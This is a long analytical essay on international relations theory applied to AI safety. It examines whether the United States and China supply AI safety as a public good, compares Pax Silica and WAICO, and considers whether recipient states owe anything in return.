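*Competing powers and global leadership in the 21st century*, a 2025 article in *International Politics*, argues that the United States and China both hold the position of hegemon for now, whereas the arguments so far treat them as rivals for it. In this theory of dual hegemony, China concentrates on public goods related to trade and the United States on those related to international security. Together these goods encourage states to keep barriers to trade and investment low and firms to do business abroad. The two countries do not have to coordinate this, because each provides what it is best placed to provide and other states use both.

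Something similar happened with Kimi K3. A Chinese company released the model for free, and British and American testers assessed it within a week. A government in Africa or Latin America could download the model and read the testers' warning without paying for either.

The arrangement works less well in the other direction. Chinese testers can buy ordinary access to a leading American model, but they have no right to try it before release or with its safeguards off. The rest of the world therefore depends on American and British testers for independent evidence about the systems that are probably most dangerous. Dual hegemony also works best when the two goods are separate. A powerful open model can increase the safety work everyone else needs, whereas open sea lanes don't make cheap exports more dangerous.

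Buti and Bertoldi also consider the United States and China, but conclude that neither state is supplying these goods. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as supply. A state that provides a good as a by-product of its own policy is supplying it, but may stop when the policy changes. Xi and Trump have both shown interest in limiting the worst risks, as their agreement on a channel for AI incidents shows. However, Chatham House observes that in both countries the prospect of winning the race to superintelligence is a constant argument against slowing down.

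AI safety is only partly in the Kindleberger trap. Published research, test software and many evaluations have suppliers, several of which are not great powers. The trap applies to goods that require a leading state to give something up, such as early access to its models or a prompt account of its own companies' accidents. The United States could supply these goods to everyone but chooses its recipients. China has offered other countries a great deal since July, but little of this kind. Other states are willing to supply them, but they do not control the models or have access to the companies' records.

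The closest equivalent to Kindleberger's emergency lending would be for one state to warn every country quickly about a dangerous AI incident, whichever company caused it. No state has taken on that task. Britain or the EU could pass on warnings at modest cost, but only if a developer or its government told them about the incident first.

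## Whose interests does the supplier serve?

During the 1980s several scholars argued that the benevolent version of hegemonic stability theory gave the United States too much credit. Their arguments matter to any government that accepts free tests, training or warnings from a leading AI state, because that government needs to know what the supplier expects to gain and whether the supply will last.

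### Goods a hegemon can withhold

In *Public Goods, Prisoners' Dilemmas and the International Political Economy* (1984), the political scientist John Conybeare objected that free trade, the theory's main example, is not a public good, because a government can exchange access to a large market for concessions.

His other objection is that a large importer can profit from a tariff, and a made-up example shows how much this might matter. Suppose a country imports 100 tonnes of copper a year at 10 a tonne, then imposes a tariff of 1 a tonne. It buys so much copper that foreign producers have to absorb half the tariff. They now receive 9.5 a tonne, while buyers at home pay 10.5 and import only 90 tonnes. The government collects 90 in tariffs and the buyers at home lose 47.5, so the country gains 42.5 overall. The foreign producers lose 47.5.

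A hegemon that leaves its market open therefore seems to give up 42.5 a year. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, reports two estimates of what Britain gave up this way in the nineteenth century. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey put the loss at no more than 4 per cent of national income, though the economist Jagdish Bhagwati pointed out that this figure relied on intuition. Douglas Irwin, who estimated how strongly British trade responded to prices, put it at about 0.5 per cent in the very short run and much less in the long run. If Britain's example persuaded other countries to cut their tariffs, Britain gained from free trade.

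Irwin's estimates make Britain look less generous, but they also suggest that it had little to gain from exploiting its size. A country that underpays its suppliers or overcharges its customers eventually loses them to others. Conybeare acknowledged that customers might switch suppliers but replied that a state whose customers can do so is not really a hegemon. By that standard, the United States is only partly a hegemon in AI. It can charge a great deal for access to its newest closed models, but customers who can wait a few months can often use an open-weight model instead.

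If a state could withhold a good but gives it to everyone, the good is as useful as a public good until the state starts withholding it. The objection is therefore mostly about how far other countries can rely on the state to keep supplying the good.

### What the supplier gains

Bruce Russett, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony* (1985) that although the United States had a smaller share of the world's resources than in 1950, its control over outcomes had not declined substantially, especially in security. Most writers on the subject by then assumed that American hegemony had largely gone, and they had to explain why the order it supported had survived. Russett attributed the continued control largely to the kind of goods the United States had supplied. Many were private goods that benefited the United States in particular, including "cultural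 hegemony", the spread of American ideas and values.

American support for the European Economic Community shows how a private gain can accompany an apparent sacrifice. The community's common tariff discriminated against American exports, so supporting it looked generous. Gowa suggests that the United States expected Europe to unite anyway and used its support to influence the terms. The community agreed to treat foreign-owned companies like its own, so American firms could avoid the tariff by building factories in member countries.

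The United States also gains from issuing the currency that other countries hold. In the 1960s the French finance minister, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, called this an "exorbitant privilege". If foreigners hold $5 trillion of American government debt, and their demand for it lowers the interest rate by half a percentage point, the American government saves $25 billion a year. The same demand offsets part of this gain by raising the value of the dollar, which makes American exports more expensive.

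Robert Keohane thought the American contribution was real even though the United States gained from it. In a passage that Russett quotes, he describes a farsighted bargain in which the United States gave aid and let other countries discriminate against its exports. In return, it expected a stable, prosperous order in which "American influence would be predominant". Other countries got the aid and the open market regardless of American motives.

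Private gain can make a supplier more dependable. If publishing tests of AI models protects a government's own hospitals and banks by more than the tests cost, the government has a reason to continue whoever is in power. A government that publishes them out of goodwill may stop when the budget tightens. However, private gain also influences what the government supplies. A state that wants its companies to sell more models abroad has a reason to publish tests in which they do well, and critics suspected this motive behind the American evaluation of DeepSeek.

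### Who chooses the goods

The British scholar Susan Strange thought that writers on hegemony should have been studying structural power, the ability to shape the conditions under which other states make their choices. Strange (1987), in *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony*, identifies four structures in which states and companies operate (security, production, finance and knowledge) and concludes that the United States dominated all four.

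A state with structural power can get its way without threatening anyone. If most institutes adopt one country's test for dangerous AI abilities, that country has in effect decided which abilities count as dangerous. Suppose the test covers cyberattacks and biological weapons. A government mainly worried about fraud in a language the testers don't speak will receive a free, well-made test that doesn't address its problem. Its priorities may also drop off the international agenda, although nobody argued against them.

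Trade history suggests that even a dominant state has limited control over the agenda. In 1947 the American delegation came to trade talks in Geneva with authority from Congress to halve American tariffs. In return, it wanted other countries to abolish their preferences, the lower tariffs they charged favoured partners. Ruggie, in *International regimes, transactions, and change* (1982), notes that some 70 per cent of Britain's preferences survived the talks. The United States also weakened its own case by making preferential agreements with Cuba and the Philippines at the time.

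Ruggie also reports that the economist Peter Kenen thought the Bretton Woods monetary rules, apart from the credit arrangements, would have looked much the same without an American hegemon, because the main countries already agreed on the design. But Kenen doubted that these countries would have accepted equal treatment in trade without American pressure. On this view, structural power matters most where governments disagree about what they want. Governments probably agree more about preventing AI-assisted biological attacks than about acceptable speech or surveillance, so a leading state has more room to impose its preferences on speech and surveillance.

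Strange did not want the United States to stop supplying public goods. She thought other rich countries should press it to recognise its power, and she hoped it would again act as hegemon for the general good.

### A theory from the leading state

In *Exploring the "Myth" of Hegemonic Stability* (1990), Isabelle Grunberg asked why hegemonic stability theory had stayed popular despite weak evidence. She compared it with old myths in which a good ruler presides over a golden age, then falls, and disorder lasts until a saviour arrives. She thought the theory appealed to people partly because they already knew this story.

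She found the same effect in Kindleberger's argument that, for the world economy to be stabilised, there has to be a stabiliser. The sentence seems almost true by definition because stabilising is something somebody does. This wording makes it easy to miss that an economy can also be stable without anybody stabilising it.

*The 'Necessary' Hegemon Revisited*, an opinion column hostile to American power, quotes Grunberg's judgement that the theory is "of American origin" and strongly biased towards the United States. The theory portrays the leading state as generous and small states as selfish free riders. Strange suspected that claims of American hegemony's end were self-serving in a different way, since a country that has lost its power can't be blamed for disorder. Reich and Lebow's *Influence and Hegemony* (2017) argues that scholars often share the assumptions of their societies' elites.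 It also argues that many states perform the functions the theory assigns to a hegemon, and that their contributions do not closely follow their power. It describes China as a major supporter of the existing economic order.

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer has answered a similar charge, that American scholars protect ideas that suit American dominance. His *Benign Hegemony* asks which ideas they have suppressed and points out that academics make their names by challenging accepted views. The debate over hegemonic stability supports this point, because Russett, Strange and Grunberg all published their criticisms in *International Organization*, one of the field's main American journals. But Grunberg's argument doesn't require suppression, because a bias can also work by making one explanation seem so natural that few people look for others.

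A theory's origin doesn't show whether it is true, and this one is not uniformly flattering to the United States, which Kindleberger blamed for much of the Depression. Grunberg's criticism is most useful as a warning that a government's description of itself as a provider of public goods is weak evidence about what it supplies. China now has a flattering account of its own. Xi Jinping presented the country as a provider of international public goods when he opened the Shanghai conference, as Alicia García Herrero notes in the CEIAS collection on WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China founded in July 2026.

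### Networks as weapons

In May 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, many of which applied even to foreign companies with no American operations. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, complained that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". The sanctions worked on foreign companies because so much of the world's finance passes through American institutions.

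*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a shared service can become a weapon. Networks tend to develop hubs because hubs are efficient. For 200 banks to exchange messages directly with one another, they need 19,900 separate connections, but they need only 200 if they all connect to one central service. Any state with legal authority over the hub can then collect information about everyone who uses the service or cut users off, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect, respectively.

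A state also needs domestic laws and institutions that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman find that the United States and its allies, as long as they agreed with one another, could both obtain information from the messaging system that banks use for international payments and cut countries off from it. In 2012 SWIFT, which runs the system, disconnected Iranian banks after the European Union required it. On the internet, the United States could obtain information from the big American companies without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to order those companies to cut another country off.

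Only some AI safety goods create a hub that lets one government monitor others or cut them off. A government that has downloaded a published test can keep using it without the supplier knowing. If it sends incident reports to a database in another country, the host learns which of the reporting government's systems are vulnerable. If it relies on a foreign laboratory for early access to models, the laboratory's government may be able to interrupt that access just by asking, as the White House did with the British institute's access.

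Keohane and Nye expected such imbalances to shrink because they thought networks have several hubs and new connections form where the old ones leave gaps. Nye added that states are less likely to attack one another's systems when the damage would reach their own. Farrell and Newman think large networks produce lasting imbalances, and the survival of dollar-based sanctions supports their view. AI may turn out to be less concentrated than finance, because open-weight models already give governments an alternative. Using a chokepoint also gives other countries a reason to build substitutes, although for the newest models that would take a great deal of money and time.

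### Hegemons that bind themselves

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry offered the best-known defence of the American order in *After Victory* (2001), which studies the settlements after major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that has just won such a war can expect its lead to shrink. Ikenberry argued that it can gain by using its power early to build institutions that also limit its own freedom of action. Weaker states get a say in decisions and some protection against being dominated or abandoned. In return they accept the order, so the leader has less enforcing to do and keeps some of its influence after it declines.

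A supplier might want to limit its own freedom to withdraw a service, because doing so can attract partners that would otherwise stay out. Suppose a small country gains 5 in each year that it can rely on another state's testing service, but loses 20 in a year when the supplier cuts it off, because it has not built its own. If the chance of a cut-off is 30 per cent a year, relying on the service brings an average loss of 2.5 a year, so the country stays out. If an agreement with real penalties for withdrawal lowers the chance to 10 per cent, the country gains 2.5 a year on average and joins.

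*After Victory* is partly compatible with Kindleberger's account, because a powerful state still does much of the supplying. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* likewise argues that scholars were wrong to treat hegemony and institutions as rival explanations of the liberal economic order.

A state that can build an institution can often ignore it. The United States negotiated the nuclear agreement with Iran and left it three years later. Recipients can rely on a commitment only to the extent that the supplier would lose by breaking it, so they need to look at the penalties and at the supplier's record. Farrell and Newman's argument also implies that an institution that makes cooperation easier can become a hub that its most powerful member controls.

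### Five questions for an AI safety offer

Critics and defenders of hegemony all expect the supplier to gain something. They disagree about whether its gains come at other countries' expense and how much freedom the recipients keep. A government can examine both issues by asking five questions about a particular offer.

| Question | More like a public good | More like an instrument of influence |
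| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the supplier's rivals use it? | Any government can | Only friendly governments can |
| Does the recipient have to buy the supplier's technology? | It works with any developer's systems | It works only with the supplier's chips or models |
| Can the supplier withdraw it? | Recipients keep a working copy | The supplier can switch it off |
| Who sets the agenda? | Recipients help decide what it covers | The supplier decides alone |
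| Does the supplier follow the same rules? | They also apply to its own developers | They apply only to other countries' developers |

Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation software, does well on the first three because rivals can download it, it can test models from different countries, and users keep their copies. It does fairly well on the fourth because users write their own tasks. The fifth hardly applies because the software imposes no rules. Britain's early access to American models does badly on the first and third, although the results may protect people everywhere once Britain publishes them.

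A supplier can have good reasons for actions that look self-interested. An institute that refuses to share a method for drawing out a model's knowledge of biological weapons may be preventing misuse. One test is whether sharing with a rival would increase the danger to everyone or only reduce the supplier's lead. The nuclear safety devices that the United States described to the Soviet Union, for example, made both countries safer.

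An offer can also fail several of the tests and still be worth accepting. A country with no testing staff is better off with a warning system that a foreign state could switch off than with none, provided it keeps some way to cope if the system stops.

### Pax Silica and WAICO

Pax Silica and WAICO, the main American and Chinese projects for AI cooperation, are useful to compare, although neither is chiefly a safety programme. WAICO can be judged by a stricter standard because China presents it as a body for developing and governing AI that will benefit all humanity.

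Pax Silica excludes rivals by design, and some of its members are closer to the centre than others. IANS's *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026) reported that it had 24 members in June and that 35 countries had endorsed a looser joint statement on AI. Only ten countries signed the San Francisco declaration in November. China has invited even the United States to join WAICO, but WAICO is open mainly to governments. In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, argues that China prefers state-run bodies to forums that also admit companies and civil society.

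The clearest example of business between Pax Silica members involves the United Arab Emirates and the United States. According to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), the Emirates joined at the beginning of 2026, deepened its AI collaboration with the United States in April, and is to host a five-gigawatt UAE–US AI campus in Abu Dhabi. But the two governments announced the campus in 2025, before the Emirates joined, so the case doesn't show that members have to buy American. The United States also promotes exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications, and it is unclear whether members will be pressured to choose them.

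China's approach works more by attraction. García Herrero thinks China aims to make its open-weight models the world's default, partly by undercutting American prices. Anyone can run such a model without a contract with its developer, so the tie is weaker than one created by a purchase requirement. Veronika Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. China has said little about the content of WAICO's courses, but if they teach officials to work mainly with Chinese systems, the tie will grow stronger.

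**Withdrawal.** The San Francisco declaration records a "common understanding" among its signatories, which binds them less than a treaty would. Advanced chips and early access to models, the most valuable things a partner can get from the United States, depend on American rules that can change quickly. Blablová mentions short-lived export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, and thinks they may make China look like the steadier partner. WAICO rests on a treaty, and users keep the open-weight models they have downloaded, but China could still end the training, stop releasing new models or reduce its funding.

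**Agenda.** The United States convened the San Francisco meeting and chose much of the vocabulary. The declaration uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence", although Tseng reports a footnote saying that some signatories call it artificial intelligence, a small concession which shows that partners did not simply sign an American text. According to Tulsa Today, the signatories also want coordinated efforts against economic coercion. Farrell and Newman's argument raises the question of whether the signatories would include coercion by the United States. None of the five proposed working groups has complaints between members as its stated subject.

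WAICO's founding agreement commits it to "extensive consultation", as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports. Its headquarters are in Shanghai, and China will look after its operations, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale*. China is also the depositary, according to Klerk.ru. This is an administrative role, keeping the treaty and receiving the ratifications, and gives China no special vote. Much depends on the voting and budget rules, about which little was known when Blablová wrote in August. If each member has one vote and several share the costs, the others could outvote China, but this would be harder if China paid for nearly everything.

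The signatories of the San Francisco declaration agreed to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each country keeps its own rules, and the United States has not accepted a common limit on its developers. China has not said whether its developers will have to meet any standards that WAICO adopts.

| Question | Pax Silica | WAICO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can rivals use it? | No | Yes, if they are governments |
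| Must recipients buy the supplier's technology? | Unclear | Apparently not, though it may spread Chinese models |
| Can the supplier withdraw it? | Yes, for chips and models | Yes, except for models already released |
| Who sets the agenda? | Mostly the United States | Probably China, depending on the voting rules |
| Does the supplier follow the same rules? | No common rules yet | Unknown |

WAICO looks better on the first question, which is the easiest for a supplier to do well on. Much of the favourable evidence on both projects comes from the governments that run them, and some of the criticism comes from organisations that oppose China's approach to human rights. Both projects are too young to have faced a dispute between the leading state and the other members.

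The clearest test of WAICO would be its first safety standard. Blablová describes weaker safeguards in some leading Chinese models, so a strict standard would probably burden Chinese developers more than most. If China supported such a standard and made its developers comply, it would be accepting a limit on itself for other countries' benefit. A comparable step for the United States would be to guarantee its partners early access to new models for testing, under an agreement that the White House could not suspend just by asking the companies.

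## Does receiving safety goods oblige other states to accept the risks?

A leading AI state that gives other governments free tests or warnings may want something back. It could argue that it pays for safety research, evaluations and incident reports that benefit other states, and that anyone who benefits from the efforts of others owes them a fair return. On this argument, other states should accept its lead in AI and the risks that come with that lead.

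This argument is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any government. Its moral premise comes from a long debate about why citizens should obey the law. The philosophers in that debate wrote about neighbours and citizens, so the applications to AI below extend their arguments to a case they did not discuss, except where a named work makes the connection.

### Fair play

In 1955 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out the principle that when people limit their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from others who benefit. John Rawls, an American philosopher, developed the idea and called the resulting duty fair play. *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* (Klosko, 1987) gives the example of four people who dig a well, where anyone else who draws water ought to share the work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia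 of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, a free rider does wrong even if the scheme would survive without his help.

If the United States and China agreed to limit the training of the most dangerous AI systems, both would be giving something up, and a third state that was safer as a result would have a duty of fair play not to let its own developers exceed the limit. But the leading states have accepted no such limit, so when they ask others to accept the risks, they are asking them to tolerate a lack of restraint. Hart described nearly the opposite case, in which people who restrain themselves are owed the same restraint by those who benefit.

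Rawls later narrowed the principle, arguing that people owe their fair share only if they have voluntarily accepted the benefits or used the opportunities that a scheme offers. A government that downloads Inspect, the British evaluation software, has accepted a benefit and might owe a share of the work, such as reporting faults. But a government whose citizens are safer because a Californian company trained its model to refuse dangerous requests has received a benefit without accepting it.

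Lefkowitz (2011), in *The Principle of Fairness and States’ Duty to Obey International Law*, applies this voluntary version to states. He argues that many states accept the benefits of international law and therefore have a moral duty to obey it, but that states which do not accept them have no fair-play duty. He also denies that fair play can require anyone to contribute in an unjust way. A member of the Mafia, for example, has no duty to commit murder just because it is his turn. If it is unjust to expose people to a serious risk without their agreement, no duty of fair play to a leading state could require a government to help expose its own citizens to such a risk.

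### Nozick's loudspeakers

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, rejected the principle of fairness. In one of his examples, 364 of your neighbours set up a loudspeaker system and take turns running a day of entertainment on it. You have enjoyed the broadcasts but never agreed to take part, and Nozick denied that you have to give up a day when your turn comes. In another, neighbours take turns sweeping the street, and he asked whether someone who won't take a turn has to imagine dirt as he crosses it to avoid benefiting unfairly.

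A state that never asked for frontier AI is in much the same position as the person in Nozick's example whose street is swept by others. It cannot avoid benefiting when a foreign developer makes its model safer, so on Nozick's view it owes nothing. Its case is stronger than that person's, because the developer created the risk it is reducing, while the sweepers did not dirty the street.

### Klosko's reply

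George Klosko, an American political theorist, thought Nozick's examples were convincing only because people can do without music and clean streets. He argued that people can owe a contribution to a scheme they never joined if it meets three conditions. The good must be worth the burden on the recipients, everyone must need it for an acceptable life, and the scheme must share its benefits and burdens fairly. In his main example, the people of a small territory introduce compulsory military service because hostile neighbours threaten to massacre them. Klosko thinks a resident who never agreed to the scheme, and would rather carry on as usual, plainly has a duty to do his part.

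This reply helps the leading states' case, because people need protection from a worldwide AI catastrophe as much as they need protection from a massacre. A government cannot refuse to contribute just because it never asked for the protection. It can still dispute the other two conditions.

Klosko thinks the duty to contribute lasts only while the benefits clearly outweigh the burdens. He also denies that people have to join a defence that will almost certainly fail. In Thucydides' history, Melos faced an Athenian force it could not resist, and its citizens were likely to die if they fought and lost. Klosko thinks no individual citizen had a duty to fight. AI safety is not hopeless, but nobody knows whether today's methods will control much more capable systems, so a state could doubt that the protection is worth the burden without being a free rider.

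The leading states would find it even harder to show that the arrangement is fair. The profits, tax revenue and military advantages of frontier AI go mostly to the states that build it, while a catastrophe would harm people everywhere. If that division of benefits and risks is unfair, then on Klosko's account the duty to contribute no longer applies.

It is also unclear whether Klosko's argument applies across borders. He counts people as members of a scheme if they benefit from it directly, and sets aside spillovers, such as the advantage of living next to an orderly country. His *Cosmopolitanism, Political Obligation, and the Welfare State* uses public goods such as security to explain why people have special duties to their compatriots. When an American agency tests a model to protect American hospitals, the extra safety in Kenya looks like a spillover.

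Another of Klosko's examples fits AI better than the threatened massacre. Car exhaust is making the air in a territory dangerous to breathe, so the residents restrict driving and require everyone to modify their cars. Klosko thinks a driver has a duty to comply even if they would rather not. That duty is to pollute less. A resident without a car has little to change, and is not obliged to let the drivers keep polluting just because they now pollute less. Most states are like that resident, which is one reason to keep the main duty on the few that build frontier AI.

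### A protector that produces the danger

The stabilising state in Kindleberger's account mostly deals with dangers it did not create, such as the Viennese bank failure of 1931, although American tariffs and the fall in American lending had made the slump worse. The leading AI states, however, are offering to reduce a danger that comes largely from systems their own companies build, and they could also reduce it by slowing that development.

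Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, distinguishes a racketeer, who produces a danger and charges for the shield against it, from a legitimate protector, who provides a shield that people need but has little control over whether the danger appears. He applies the distinction to European governments, which taxed their subjects to pay for protection and often provoked the wars themselves. In his view, a government runs a protection racket to the extent that the threats are imaginary or result from its own activities. He means this as an analogy and admits that the essay offers "no evidence worthy of the name".

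A leading AI state acts as a legitimate protector when it warns other countries about a rival's model, as the United States did with Kimi K3. Its position is more awkward when it makes its own companies' models less dangerous, because it has considerable control over that danger. Even then, it isn't a racketeer if it charges nothing, and published research is free. A free safety programme starts to resemble a racket when the state providing it claims that other states must accept its risks in return.

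Motive also differs, since racketeers threaten harm to sell protection, whereas AI companies build systems to use and sell them. Nozick argues that an author who discovers an embarrassing fact about someone may charge for leaving it out of his book, but only as much as he expects to lose in royalties. A racketeer may not charge for holding back, because morality already forbids the harm he threatens.

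A company that delays a profitable model to make it safer resembles the author if it had a right to release the model, and the racketeer if it did not. So the disagreement is partly about how much risk a state may impose on foreigners. Nozick also thought that people who ban a risky activity should compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. States that demanded a halt to frontier training might therefore owe the leaders compensation, but only if the leaders stopped.

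### Rivals and benefits

A leading state can reply that if it did not build these systems, its rivals would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that some people treat the risk of misaligned AI as an argument for racing. They presumably think a careful developer should get there first. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says that competition between AI laboratories took on a "fierce geopolitical dimension" once DeepSeek and Alibaba introduced their models.

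Nozick came across the same problem in discussing blackmail. He argued that a blackmailer's silence is not a productive service, because the victim would be as well off if the blackmailer did not exist. In a footnote, he considered the case where somebody else would have found the secret and demanded more, but he thought it was not worth the effort to restate his point precisely enough to exclude such cases. The leaders in AI rely on this kind of case when they argue that, without them, others would build the technology less safely.

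They can also point out that AI brings benefits. Some of these create no debt because the users pay for them, as when a hospital buys access to a model. Others, such as a cheap drug that researchers found with the help of AI, could reach people who bought nothing, and these should be counted.

### Compared with what?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small state would lose 1,000 in an AI catastrophe. One leading state builds all the most dangerous systems, and its safety programme keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 4 per cent a year. The small state's expected loss is therefore 40 a year. Whether the leader has helped the small state depends on what would have happened otherwise.

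| What would have happened otherwise | Chance of catastrophe per year | Small state's expected loss | Effect of the leader's actual conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The leader builds the systems without a safety programme | 10% | 100 | 60 better |
| A less careful rival builds them instead | 8% | 80 | 40 better |
| States agree on slower, closely inspected development | 1% | 10 | 30 worse |
| Nobody builds them | 0% | 0 | 40 worse |

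The leader does the same thing in every row. Comparing its conduct with having no safety programme shows that the programme is worth having, but takes for granted the decision to build, which other states might object to. A driver who brakes before hitting a pedestrian does less damage than one who doesn't, but the pedestrian owes him nothing for braking. Comparing the leader's conduct with slower development raises an objection that critics of fair play have made about ordinary politics, which is that people who gain from an existing scheme might have gained more from a different one.

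Nozick's test for a protection racket is whether you are better off than if the racketeers had nothing to do with you. To apply it here, we have to guess how likely a rival would be to take the leader's place. If that probability is *q*, the small state's expected loss without the leader is 80*q*. The leader's presence helps only if 80*q* is more than 40, which means *q* must be above one half.

If AI is worth 15 a year to the small state whoever builds it, its net loss is 25 with the leader and 65*q* without, so the threshold for *q* falls to about 38 per cent. If AI were worth more than 40 a year, the small state would be better off with the leader than in a world where nobody built it. These figures are averages, though, and a government may reasonably refuse to weigh ordinary income against a loss from which it could never recover. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* reports that many people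 think it imprudent to ignore a potential catastrophe even when its probability is low or uncertain, and suggests that the precautionary principle may apply.

The reply about rivals also depends on the leader's systems replacing the rival's. At present the United States and China both build them, so their risks combine. If the leader has a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the rival has an 8 per cent chance and the two are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.96 × 0.92), or 11.7 per cent. The small state then expects to lose about 117 a year, against 80 if the rival built alone. To make up for the risk it adds, the leader would have to make its rival safer. If its published methods cut the rival's chance to 4 per cent, the combined chance would be 7.8 per cent, and the small state would be barely better off than with the rival alone.

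Each leading state can excuse itself by saying that the other would build the AI systems anyway. If both do this, neither accepts responsibility for the risk a small state faces. The small state could fairly compare its position with a world in which both held back. How realistic that world is depends largely on the two leading states.

On Lefkowitz's view, a state accepts a benefit only if it believes that it gains overall, whatever baseline it uses, so he does not need to settle which baseline is right. If a government sincerely compares its position with a world without frontier AI and concludes that it has not gained, it has accepted nothing, and a leading state cannot obligate it by proposing a different comparison. This favors the recipients, but Lefkowitz acknowledges that others may suspect a lie when someone's estimate of the benefits seems deeply unreasonable.

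### Consent, a voice and compensation

A government could expressly agree by treaty to bear certain risks, whereas few citizens have ever expressly consented to their government. A country that accepted specified risks in exchange for early test results would be obliged to bear them, though the obligation would come more from its promise than from fair play.

A country's promise to accept the risks would mean little unless it knew what they were and could refuse them. Leading states and their companies hold much of the evidence about the risks, and a country that refuses to sign faces nearly the same danger as one that signs. Consent theorists face a similar problem in explaining how citizens can refuse an obligation to the state. Harry Beran proposed that people who decline to accept this obligation should be able to emigrate, secede or move to a territory for dissenters, but no territory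 would be beyond the reach of a worldwide catastrophe.

A leading state might argue that other states would be wrong to refuse the risks. The philosopher David Estlund argues that a refusal to consent has no force when the person ought to have consented. His critics wonder whether the duty then comes directly from whatever made the refusal wrong, in which case consent adds nothing. Either way, the leader would have to show that a government does wrong by refusing to expose its own citizens to a risk, which would be difficult while the leader had a safer option.

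Giving other states a say in the decision would make more difference. *Fair Play and Discretionary Response* (Klosko, 2025) describes neighbours who trim the trees on their street and then demand that Clara, who benefits, paint the firehouse red. Klosko considers the demand unfair, even if the trimmed trees benefit her more than the painting would burden her, because the neighbours had a say in it and she did not. A leading state treats others the same way if it decides alone that they should repay it by accepting risk.

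Klosko is stricter about goods that people cannot do without. In his example, a woman called up for two years of military service may not make documentaries about the army instead, even if she thinks they are an equal contribution. Both sides in such a dispute tend to overrate their own contributions, so he would settle it by democratic vote and expect the losers to comply. If states had a real vote on when a developer must stop, those that lost would have a much weaker complaint about the risk. The voting rule would matter, because Klosko defends democracy as a way of treating people equally, and one vote per state would give a citizen of Luxembourg far more weight than a citizen of India.

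Tilly's history suggests that the leaders are unlikely to offer such a vote unprompted. In his account, European rulers conceded protection and limits on their own power because their subjects resisted exploitation. He also uses the economic historian Frederic Lane's model, in which a prince who can protect his subjects for 50 but taxes them 75 keeps 25 as tribute. The model implies that a government controlled by its citizens would keep both the cost of protection and the tribute low. Voters in a leading state may have some such control, but people in the other countries it protects have none.

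A leading state could also compensate other states for the risk it imposes on them. In the example with a single leader, the small state would need 40 a year to be as well off on average as in a world without frontier AI, or 25 if AI already brought it 15. The leader would have to pay in advance, since a worldwide catastrophe might leave nobody to pay or be paid. If the small state had not agreed, payment would still leave it with a risk it had not chosen, and money could not replace lost lives.

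Some safety goods, such as training another country's officials or testing a rival's model for it, could count towards the compensation for the risk. Work that makes the leader's own systems safer could not, because the expected loss of 40 already takes it into account. A state that accepted goods of the first kind would not owe the leader anything for them, because they would be part of its compensation.
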